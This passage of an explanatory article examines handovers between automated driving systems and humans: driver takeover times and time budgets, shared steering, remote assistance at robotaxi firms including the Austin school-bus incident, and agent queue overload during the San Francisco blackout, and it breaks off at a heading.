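During a minimum-risk manoeuvre, the hazard lights flash and the driver can still take over. The car should stop where the risk is lowest, for example on the hard shoulder, but a car that cannot change lanes by itself stops in its own lane. Afterwards, the car must not move off without the driver, who can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

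### How long drivers take

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeover time, time budgets and takeover quality. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. Some other researchers measure until the driver's hands reach the wheel. Liang and colleagues avoid that measure because it is closer to a reflex and varies little between situations.

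Even with a single definition, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies in a pool of 520 cases from published research, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers were slower than younger ones in one experiment but no slower in another.

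Averages are a poor basis for design because most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. In medium traffic, the same group of young drivers averaged 3.32 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would need 6.2 seconds, nearly all of the 7-second budget that researchers often test.

### How much time to give them

Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into two parts:

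time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time between the driver's first conscious input and the point where the system reaches its limit, which the driver needs to finish the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds from the budgets that earlier researchers recommended, so most of the budget comes after the driver has started to act.

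Takeover time also depends on how much time drivers are given. In one study, drivers given 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds to take over. Drivers with little time hurry and tend to overreact, so a short takeover time may be a sign of pressure rather than of a good handback.

Too long a budget can also cause problems. If the request comes well before any visible reason for it, the driver may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Drivers who always have plenty of time may become complacent, and handing back control earlier than necessary is inefficient and annoying. Liang and colleagues draw the relationship as an upside-down U, in which results improve as the budget grows, peak, and then slowly get worse.

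Nobody has measured that curve, and there is little evidence for its downward side. The review lists recommendations from 11 studies, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, so those experiments could not have found a point at which extra time did harm. Researchers who tested budgets of up to 60 seconds settled on 10, partly for efficiency. In another study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The danger of too little time is much better established than the danger of too much, which seems to be more about comfort and trust than crashes.

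Liang and colleagues favour an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need in this traffic and adds a suitable buffer. The car could use cameras to track where the driver is looking and sensors to detect whether their hands are near the wheel. This would be useful for exits and other events the car knows about in advance. But if the driver needs 12 seconds and the cones are 7 seconds away, a better prediction won't give the driver more time. The car has to slow down or get an earlier warning, perhaps by radio.

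### A fast response can be a blind one

Most takeover experiments use driving simulators, where researchers can repeat the same emergency without endangering anyone. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) summarises road studies in which drivers responded faster than in simulators and became faster still over several rides. Liang and colleagues report an average response time of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, although manufacturers' figures may largely describe test drivers who were already watching the road.

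Attention recovers much more slowly. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues' summary, drivers on real roads needed at least 15 seconds before they looked at the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving. At 130 km/h, if a driver turns the wheel 2 seconds after the request, the car has already travelled 72 metres, and it will travel another 470 metres before the 15 seconds are up. The regulation's 10 seconds give drivers ample time to make a first response but not to regain their full attention.

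Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how time affects the driver's decision. They asked 315 people to rate, on a 21-point scale, what they would gain or lose by following or ignoring a car's advice in various situations. Then, in a simulator, the car told other drivers how accurate it was before giving them advice. The researchers valued each choice by averaging its ratings for correct and incorrect advice, weighted by the car's accuracy. For example, with invented numbers, if braking rates +8 when the car is right about an obstacle and −2 when it is wrong, and the car is right 80% of the time, braking is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6.

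With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, drivers' choices came close to the best available by this measure. With less, they fell back on simple, cautious rules, such as always avoiding a collision whatever the car advised. Such rules allow a fast response that would often be sensible, but they take little account of the actual situation. Swerving away from a cone, for example, is a bad choice if there is a lorry in the next lane. The 3.5-second figure comes from two experiments with 54 people each and covers only a choice about the car's advice, so it is not a safe time budget for a whole takeover.

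### The seconds after the switch

The danger may keep growing after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models on real roads. From these, they selected the 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights.

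The main measure is time to collision, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision fell to a lower minimum in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

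Part of this decline is simple geometry. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b the difference in braking between the two cars, time to collision changes at a rate of

−1 + (s × b) / c²

Suppose the gap to the car in front is 30 metres and closing at 10 metres a second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the driver then brakes 2.5 m/s² harder than the car in front, the gap stops closing with 10 metres to spare. Time to collision still falls to about 2.8 seconds before it recovers, because it rises from the start only if the extra braking exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which is 3.3 m/s² here. A drop in time to collision after a takeover can therefore be part of an adequate response.

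Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 cases of rapid closing as safety-critical. In 40% of them, time to collision fell below 2 seconds. The records cannot show whether the system would have braked in time if the driver had not intervened.

These figures show that the moment the system switches off is too early to judge whether a handback has succeeded. They don't estimate what happens after a Level 3 request, because they all come from Level 2 systems, whose drivers are already supposed to be watching the road. A Level 3 driver who looks up from a film at first knows less about the traffic, but the car may also ask for help before any danger is close.

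### Late responses, confusion and needless takeovers

Wang and Zhou cite earlier measurements in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no urgency. A Level 3 car travelling at 130 km/h that begins braking 10 seconds after its request would be stationary about 19 seconds after the request, so the slowest of those drivers would find it already stopped on the motorway with its hazard lights on. Such a late response would appear in the car's records as a request, a stronger warning and an automatic stop. A driver may also wake up halfway through the stop and take over a car that is slowing sharply, with traffic coming up behind.

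Confusion over who is driving is harder to spot. Bazilinskyy and colleagues list it among the problems researchers have observed on real roads after a handback from Level 3. Under the regulation, a driver can override the system, for example by braking, while it is still active. A driver who brakes without holding the wheel may therefore think they have taken over when the system is still steering. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a driver who switches the system off without noticing leaves nobody steering, so the regulation requires protection against accidental switching, such as a double press of the button.

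A short overlap between driver and system is normal. In Wang and Zhou's data, 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering began while the system was still active, typically less than a tenth of a second before it switched off. The overlap becomes a problem when it lasts long enough for the driver to rely on the wrong belief.

Drivers also take over when they don't have to. Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied this on Dutch roads in November 2024 with eight professional driving assessors. Each sat in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen that showed the road ahead, while a hidden driver in front imitated an automated system in traffic jams. The assessors received 88 takeover requests and took over another 43 times without one. Many of these 43 takeovers came after the car had left a large gap to the vehicle in front. A long gap in a jam is more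 of a nuisance than a danger, and the assessors often wanted to keep traffic moving.

The researchers conclude that safe use of such a system requires active monitoring, which blurs the line between Level 2 and Level 3. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, because they had told the assessors to monitor the system and take over whenever they felt it necessary. The eight assessors were also expert examiners, who are unlikely to behave like ordinary drivers watching a film. The 43 takeovers do show that a person can take over from a machine that is driving safely because they dislike how it drives. Each of these takeovers carries some risk, since it replaces a working system with a driver who may have only glanced at the road.

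### Sharing the wheel for a few seconds

Some engineers want to replace the sudden switch with a gradual transfer. In its simplest form, the steering command u is a weighted average of the human's command, u_h, and the machine's, u_m:

u(t) = α(t) × u_h(t) + [1 − α(t)] × u_m(t)

The driver's share of control, α, rises from 0 to 1 during the transfer. In a steady five-second transfer, it rises by 0.2 every second. If the driver turns the wheel 10 degrees to the left when α is 0.25, and the machine's command is 2 degrees to the left, the combined steering command is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 degrees to the left. Blending the two commands reduces the effect of an exaggerated first movement, which is useful if people tend to overreact.

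Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, simulated a more elaborate handover. They modelled the driver and the machine as two controllers turning the same steering wheel. Each is penalised for straying from its intended path and for steering effort, and each chooses its best steering in response to the other. The researchers shifted control by gradually raising the driver's penalty for straying and lowering the machine's, rather than by averaging the two commands directly. As the penalties changed, the driver did more of the correcting.

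Shehmar and colleagues compared several ways of shifting control between the machine and the driver, including a sudden switch, a steady shift, an equal split and an adaptive method that gives the machine more control when the car strays from its path. The simulated car had to change lanes at 120 km/h to avoid an obstacle 7 seconds away, or change lanes and then return (a double lane change). The sudden switch had the highest total error in both tests. In the double lane change, the equal split reduced the error by 10.64%. The adaptive method did better still, with a reported further reduction of 14.44%, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that is relative to the sudden switch or the equal split.

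These transfers were tested only on driver models, built from data on ten drivers aged 23 to 32 who steered along a set path in a simulator. The models were attentive from the start, unlike someone looking up from a film. The error score also includes the driver's own steering, which favors any method that leaves more of the work to the machine. In the published formula for the adaptive method, the driver's share of control never exceeds one half during the transfer, so it still jumps to full control at the end.

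A more basic problem is that both controllers were trying to follow the same path, whereas a car often requests help because it cannot interpret what is ahead. If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right, an equal average of the two sends the car straight into it. Gradual transfer therefore seems best suited to handbacks where the machine is still tracking the road correctly, such as a planned exit. If the machine has misread the road, the driver needs to be able to overrule it at once.

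### Why carmakers are giving it up

Carmakers are already retreating from this kind of handback, with BMW dropping its Level 3 system and Mercedes-Benz likely to follow. They are doing so even though international rules are in place. Regulation 157 entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record, and governments are still refining it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* records a vote of 37 to 0 for changes that include tighter conditions for automatic lane changes. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, last updated in May 2026, still describes the technology as one of the first on sale that lets a driver safely hand over control.

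The handback rules help explain the commercial reasons S&P Global gives, especially high cost and weak demand. The manufacturer has to pay for a system that monitors the driver, normally keeps driving for at least 10 seconds after alerting the driver to take over, and can stop the car by itself. The buyer may look away, but only on certain roads, and must stay awake, belted and ready to drive. At the original limit of 60 km/h, the system is useful on a motorway mainly in traffic jams. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that, to go faster, it must also be able to change lanes during a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which makes it more complex.

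A Level 2 system avoids much of this expense because the driver remains responsible throughout. But when the system reaches its limits, the driver must take over, and may get neither a request nor 10 seconds to respond. Carmakers that return to Level 2 don't have to regain the attention of a driver who has stopped watching, but they rely on the driver to keep watching while the car does most of the driving.

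## Asking a person for a judgement while the machine keeps driving

The machine can keep driving while a person supplies the one judgement it lacks. This spares the person the hardest part of a handback, but they can still give a wrong answer, and the machine may act on it.

### A driver who can see further than the car

Walch, Woide and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperative Overtaking*, tested this with a driver in the seat. Their simulated car, set to travel at 100 km/h on a two-lane country road, caught up with a car doing 70 km/h. The slower car blocked the simulated car's sensors, so they could not detect whether the oncoming lane was clear. The simulated car followed 18 metres behind, and its touchscreen showed the question "Would you like to overtake?" If the driver approved, the car pulled out, which took 2 to 3 seconds. Its sensors then had a clear view, and it finished overtaking by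 itself. Either the driver or the software could cancel while the car was pulling out.

In one version, drivers tapped a button to approve the manoeuvre and tapped it again to cancel. In the other, they held the button down to approve it and let go to cancel.

The 32 participants came from a university and were 24 years old on average. They played a memory game on the touchscreen until each request appeared. For the first 12 requests, the oncoming lane was clear, and participants took about 2.5 seconds on average to approve. The researchers then placed an oncoming car about 246 metres away at the moment of the request, without warning the participants. The two cars were closing at about 170 km/h, so they would meet in roughly 5 seconds.

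Eight of the 32 drivers waited for the oncoming car to pass. The other 24 approved the manoeuvre too early at least once, and the software had to cancel it in 20 of the 32 trials. When it did, the oncoming car was on average 75 metres away, or about 1.6 seconds at the cars' closing speed.

This error rate is probably much higher than it would be on a real road. Walch and colleagues chose the short following distance to restrict the drivers' view and provoke mistakes, and after 12 clear roads in a row, the drivers expected another. The drivers may also have relied on the software to protect them. The researchers suspect that some kept approving until the car accepted, and one participant reported using the button to see the oncoming lane. In seven trials, the software had to cancel twice. Another participant said that seeing the software cancel had substantially increased their trust in it.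 A software veto can therefore make people less careful about the answers it is supposed to check.

The drivers also concentrated on the road ahead and paid less attention to everything else. When a car was approaching, only 6 of the 27 drivers with usable eye-tracking data looked in the rear-view mirror before they first answered, although another car was following them. About two-thirds of the participants still preferred this arrangement to overtaking manually.

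A better view might have prevented some of the mistakes. In Pichen and colleagues' *Should I stay or Should I go*, 27 people in a simulator could use a function called Sneak Peek to shift the car sideways and see past the vehicle ahead before they decided. The paper describes cooperation between driver and car as feasible and comfortable in non-critical situations, and the simulator evidence supports little beyond that.

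### What a remote assistant does

A driverless taxi that needs a human judgement has to request it from someone outside the car. In early 2026, seven American companies described how they handle such requests in letters to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the practice. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, lets its remote staff give only information and advice, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck defaults to a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

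Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has explained its system in the most detail, in *Fleet response* (2024) and its letter to Markey. A request works roughly like this.

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question. For example, it may ask which lane an unusual arrangement of cones is meant to close. It may ask even when it is confident enough to proceed.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to an available agent with a certificate for that type of request. Agents do not watch particular cars, and they return to a shared pool after each answer.
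3. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
4. The agent answers. The simplest requests are for facts, such as whether the car is empty. For harder ones, the agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.
5. The software compares a proposed path with current conditions and then follows it, delays it or rejects it.

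The car keeps making its own decisions throughout, and Waymo reports that most questions resolve themselves before an agent answers. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent spends looking. Waymo and the other six companies declined to say how often their vehicles ask.

Some companies ask people to judge a plan as well as the scene. When one of Motional's cars is blocked at a pick-up point, it stops and sends the agent a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. Asking about a plan has an advantage over asking only about facts, because the agent can see what the car will do with the answer.

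The questions also change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has fallen to about 6% because the cars have become better at driving around them. An agent's past accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how well they will answer the questions that remain.

### Driving from a distance

Remote driving gives the distant person the steering, brakes and accelerator. Tesla permits it for its robotaxis as a last resort, to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph (16 km/h). The car must also check the connection quality before the operator takes control.

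Waymo states that it does not use remote drivers. However, a remote agent can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training.

The speed limits make sense because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the operator. If it takes 0.3 seconds each way, the operator sees a picture that is 0.3 seconds old, and a command to brake takes another 0.3 seconds to arrive. In those 0.6 seconds, a car travels about 2.7 metres at 10 mph but nearly 22 metres at 130 km/h, not counting the operator's reaction time.

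*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws on the letters and follow-up questions. It cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and gives these one-way latency figures.

| Company | Typical latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | None reported |
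| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | None reported |
| Nuro | 200 | None reported |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | None reported |
| Zoox | None reported | 333 |
| Aurora | None reported | None reported |
| Tesla | None reported | None reported |

Tesla's blank row matters most, because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets people drive its cars remotely at up to 10 mph. For remote assistance, the differences between companies matter less than Markey's office suggests, because the figures cover only transmission. If an agent needs 5 seconds to look at the scene and answer, the whole exchange takes 5.3 seconds from a Waymo centre in the US and 5.5 seconds from one abroad. The answer goes out of date mostly while the agent is thinking. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous.

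### The school bus in Austin

An incident in Texas shows how a remote answer can go wrong even when no one is driving the vehicle remotely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side, were out. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central barrier. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. Texas law requires drivers approaching a school bus with these signals on to stop and stay stopped.

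An empty Waymo car, coming the other way in the left eastbound lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

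Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. It also criticised Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines. But this agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake. A slow connection probably does not either, because the stop arms stayed out until after the car had passed, and a picture half a second old should still have shown them.

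The incident also doesn't fit the software fault that Waymo had already reported. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, Waymo explained why its cars had been passing school buses that autumn. The cars slowed or stopped correctly, but then sometimes calculated that they were obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle and moved out of its way. Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident. In January the car also stopped correctly and then set off too soon, but it did so after a person had given it a wrong answer.

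The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see or how long the answer took. Its account is preliminary, and it had published no later findings on the incident by November 2026. It has also added a case from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

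### Why the software did not refuse

All seven companies told Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox made one of the strongest promises, saying its robotaxi would ignore guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". In a letter dated five weeks after the Austin incident, Waymo wrote that its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions and can reject other advice.

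This safeguard probably works better for proposed paths than for answers to questions of fact. If an agent proposes a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. Waymo has published a video of a car doing this. An answer to a question of fact is harder to check, because the car asks when its own evidence is inconclusive. In Austin, the lane past the bus may well have been clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. Passing was illegal because the bus's signals were on, which is what the car had asked about.

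The car could still have compared the answer with its own estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its cameras put the chance that the signals were on at 90%, and that agents answer this kind of question correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155

That is far too high for passing a bus full of children when the alternative is a short wait. If the car had started at 50%, the same answer would lower the figure to 2%. A car that weighs the answer against its own evidence would wait in the first case, while a car that replaces its estimate with the answer would go in both. The NTSB has not published the Austin car's own estimate, so it is unclear whether the car ignored good evidence or had little.

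The incident shows that the safeguard does not catch every unsafe answer, so Markey's office was right to doubt the broad claim that unsafe advice is rejected. One incident is not enough to show how often the safeguard fails.

Waymo's public replies have been about school buses in general. In the recall filing, the company accepted that passing a stopped school bus may carry more risk than waiting, but pointed out that no such pass had led to a collision and that the car's sensors could still detect people. These points are only partly reassuring, because a child can step out from behind a bus too late for any car to stop. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes another Austin incident in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

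The same article reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the 2025 correction was adequate, because most of the known violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The reply does not explain why a car followed a wrong answer from Waymo's staff.

### Is the assistant a driver?

Companies insist that their assistants only advise, as in the title of Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the assistants are in a real sense drivers. An assistant who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, he writes, and he cites a reported Waymo mishap in which this happened. Waymo calls the assistant's answer "just one additional input", but Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal in a modern car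 is also one input among many to a computer. He writes that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it requests help, then returns to Level 4.

The Austin incident supports his main point, because the stationary car moved after a person typed or clicked "No". Agents can also direct a car more explicitly. In January 2026, after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

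The comparison with Level 2 is less convincing. Unlike a Level 2 driver, a remote assistant sees the scene for only a few seconds, answers one question and moves on to another car. If a child ran out after the assistant had answered, nobody would expect the assistant to brake. Calling assistants Level 2 drivers would give them a duty they cannot carry out.

The assistants' influence on the car still affects how companies should select and train them and hold them accountable. Koopman thinks the more important question is whether the car and the assistant together are safe enough. By that standard, a wrong answer from an assistant is a failure of the system, just as a wrong reading from a camera is.

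### Designing the question

The wording of the question deserves more attention than it gets. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, that its signals are off or that the agent cannot see them. The designers could ask about the vehicle and the signals separately and add a "cannot tell" button, much as KnowNo gives its language model a "none of the above" option. They could also state the consequence, for example that the car will pass the bus if the agent answers "No". The wording in the overtaking experiment was also weak. The driver had to judge whether the oncoming lane was clear, but the question on the screen was whether they would like to overtake, which sounds like a question about preference. These changes seem sensible, but neither Walch and colleagues nor the NTSB compared different wordings.

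Improving what the person sees has a little more support. Walch and colleagues recommend that a car ask early, keep a longer distance from the vehicle ahead and move towards the centre of the road. Their participants complained about the poor view, and most made mistakes with it. But the researchers did not repeat the test with a good view, so they cannot say how many mistakes it would have prevented. They also suggest that the car track the driver's eyes and reject an approval if the driver has not checked the traffic. A remote system could similarly require an agent to open the relevant camera view before answering.

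An answer should also expire, after a time that depends on how quickly the facts behind it can change. In the overtaking experiment, the gap to the oncoming car shrank by about 47 metres every second, so "the road is clear" was out of date within a few seconds. The answer that a vehicle is a school bus stays true, but the bus's signals can come on at any moment. May Mobility reports that its system blocks expired commands.

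Having the driver hold down a button is a simple way to make an approval expire, because the approval ends when the finger lifts. This design choice has the most direct evidence. When drivers noticed their own mistake, those holding the button cancelled after a median of 0.12 seconds, compared with 2.04 seconds for those who had to tap again. The oncoming car was 164 metres away when the holders cancelled and 92 metres away when the tappers did. However, only eight people cancelled for themselves, five by lifting a finger and three by tapping. The software had to step in about as often with either button (9 and 11 trials out of 16), and the difference could easily be chance.

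Instructions from people on the street can also go out of date. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at a junction, then temporarily lost sight of the officer when something blocked its view. The car had to decide whether the last signal it had seen still applied. Waymo finished updating its software for such cases on 6 November.

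For an action that the car cannot safely undo, such as passing a school bus or crossing the centre line, the designers could require a second opinion. In the earlier example, a second "No" from an equally reliable agent would cut the chance that the signals are on from 15.5% to about 0.4%, if the two agents make their mistakes independently. If both look at the same blurred picture, they may both miss the stop arms, a common-cause error. The second agent should therefore see another camera angle or a later image, and should not know the first answer. The case for this check rests on arithmetic, since none of the seven companies described one or reported testing one in its letter. It would also double the number of people needed for those questions, although a car that has already stopped behind a bus can usually wait for the second answer.

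A software veto has the strongest record in the simulator, where it stopped 20 of the 32 drivers from completing a dangerous manoeuvre. It worked because the sensors could detect more of the oncoming lane as the car pulled out, which gave the software evidence that the driver's answer was wrong. The car in Austin would have needed similar evidence, such as a clear reading of the bus's stop arms as it got closer, and a rule that this evidence overrides the agent's "No".

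## Having enough people to answer

Every safeguard for remote assistance depends on an agent being free when a car requests help. One usually is, because cars tend to need help at different times. But a power cut or an earthquake can cause the same problem for hundreds of cars within minutes, and then the number of agents on duty matters as much as the quality of their answers.

### The San Francisco blackout

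On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car may still request confirmation from a human agent that it can go, and it then waits until someone answers.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests than usual, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

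Waymo had 829 vehicles in the affected area at various times between noon and 11 p.m. In a blog post the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as "stoppage events", the commission's term for stops in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, and that the total may include cars held up by ordinary congestion.

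Some accounts give the number of stops as the number of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. There were only 829 robotaxis in the area, so they averaged nearly two stops each.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. That percentage doesn't measure how long the cars were stopped, so it would include a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove away. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which represents competitors of Waymo, complained that the company had not disclosed how many requests its cars sent, how long the answers took or how long the average and longest stops lasted. Anyone judging how badly the system was overloaded would need those figures.

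*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), prepared with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes the effects on city services. This timeline combines that account with Waymo's.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 | Requests to Waymo's agents rise well above normal |
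| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for a building fire, and the city sends companies an "avoid the area" notice |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call the hotline about a Waymo car that is blocking the street near the fire |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about that car |
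| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00–8:00 | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city acknowledges that its records cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. It also believes it undercounted the incidents, because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

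The late peak suggests that suspending the service took time to help. It stopped new trips but did not release cars that were already stuck. Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began, and called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

The robotaxis also blocked one another. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, noticed this in pictures from that evening. A photograph in the taxi workers' filing shows at least ten Waymo cars in a line on Broadway. If the front car is waiting for an answer, the cars behind it cannot move even if an agent has already answered them.

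Smith also says that a car that pauses in an active lane while it waits for help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 automation rather than Level 4. He wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for where a car may stop.

### How a queue forms

The companies would not tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their vehicles ask for help, so the following calculation uses assumed request rates. It is an illustration and does not reconstruct what happened in San Francisco.

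Suppose 800 vehicles share 70 agents, each answer takes one minute, and a vehicle that requests help stands still until it gets an answer. Engineers call this a closed queue because the number of vehicles is fixed and a waiting vehicle cannot make another request.

Suppose N vehicles each drive for T minutes between questions, and c human agents each take s minutes to answer one. If no vehicle has to wait for an agent, each asks a question every T + s minutes, so the fleet asks N / (T + s) questions a minute. The agents can answer at most c / s questions a minute.

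| Driving time between questions | Questions a minute if nobody waits | Agents busy | Vehicles standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 800 ÷ 121 = 6.6 | About 7 | About 7 |
| 15 minutes | 800 ÷ 16 = 50 | About 50 | About 50 |
| 6 minutes | 800 ÷ 7 = 114 | All 70 | About 380 |

In the last row, 114 questions come in each minute, but the agents can answer only 70. The queue grows until so many vehicles are waiting that the rest send only 70 questions a minute. Each answer lets a vehicle drive for six minutes, so 70 × 6 = 420 vehicles are moving at any time, and the other 380 are stopped. Of those, 70 are getting an answer and 310 are waiting for an agent. An average stop lasts 380 ÷ 70 = 5.4 minutes, although the agent spends only one minute on it.

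The agents can keep up as long as vehicles drive for at least 10.4 minutes between questions. If the interval is any shorter, the queue grows quickly. On an ordinary day, 63 of the 70 agents are idle, so a manager might reasonably conclude that the company has far too many.

The company could end the overload in several ways. It could have about 115 agents on duty, plus a few more for random peaks. It could cut the answer time to 30 seconds, which would double capacity to 140 questions a minute while demand would rise only to 123. It could take 310 vehicles off the road, leaving 490 and reducing demand to 70 questions a minute. Or it could make the vehicles ask less often. If each vehicle asked one question every 15 minutes, 70 agents would have time to spare.

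The real overload was much milder than the one in the table. Waymo's cars took 11 hours to make 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, while the vehicles in the table would make that many in well under an hour. But the calculation also understates an overload in two ways, by ignoring vehicles that block one another and by giving San Francisco all 70 agents. If another 2,200 vehicles in other cities each asked the same agents one question every two hours, and the agents took questions in order of arrival, about 480 of the 800 vehicles in San Francisco would be standing still. The California blackout would also make a car in Phoenix with a routine question wait about eight minutes for an agent.

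The cars would not correct the problem by weighing each question against its drawbacks, either. In the earlier ask-or-act example, a taxi could accept a wait of up to 7.25 minutes, so every taxi would still choose to ask if that meant stopping for 5.4 minutes. That example did not count gridlock or a late ambulance, which become likely only when many taxis stop at once. A single car cannot observe these harms, but the company can, and it could tell its cars to stop asking or to pull over when the queue gets too long.

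### What Waymo changed

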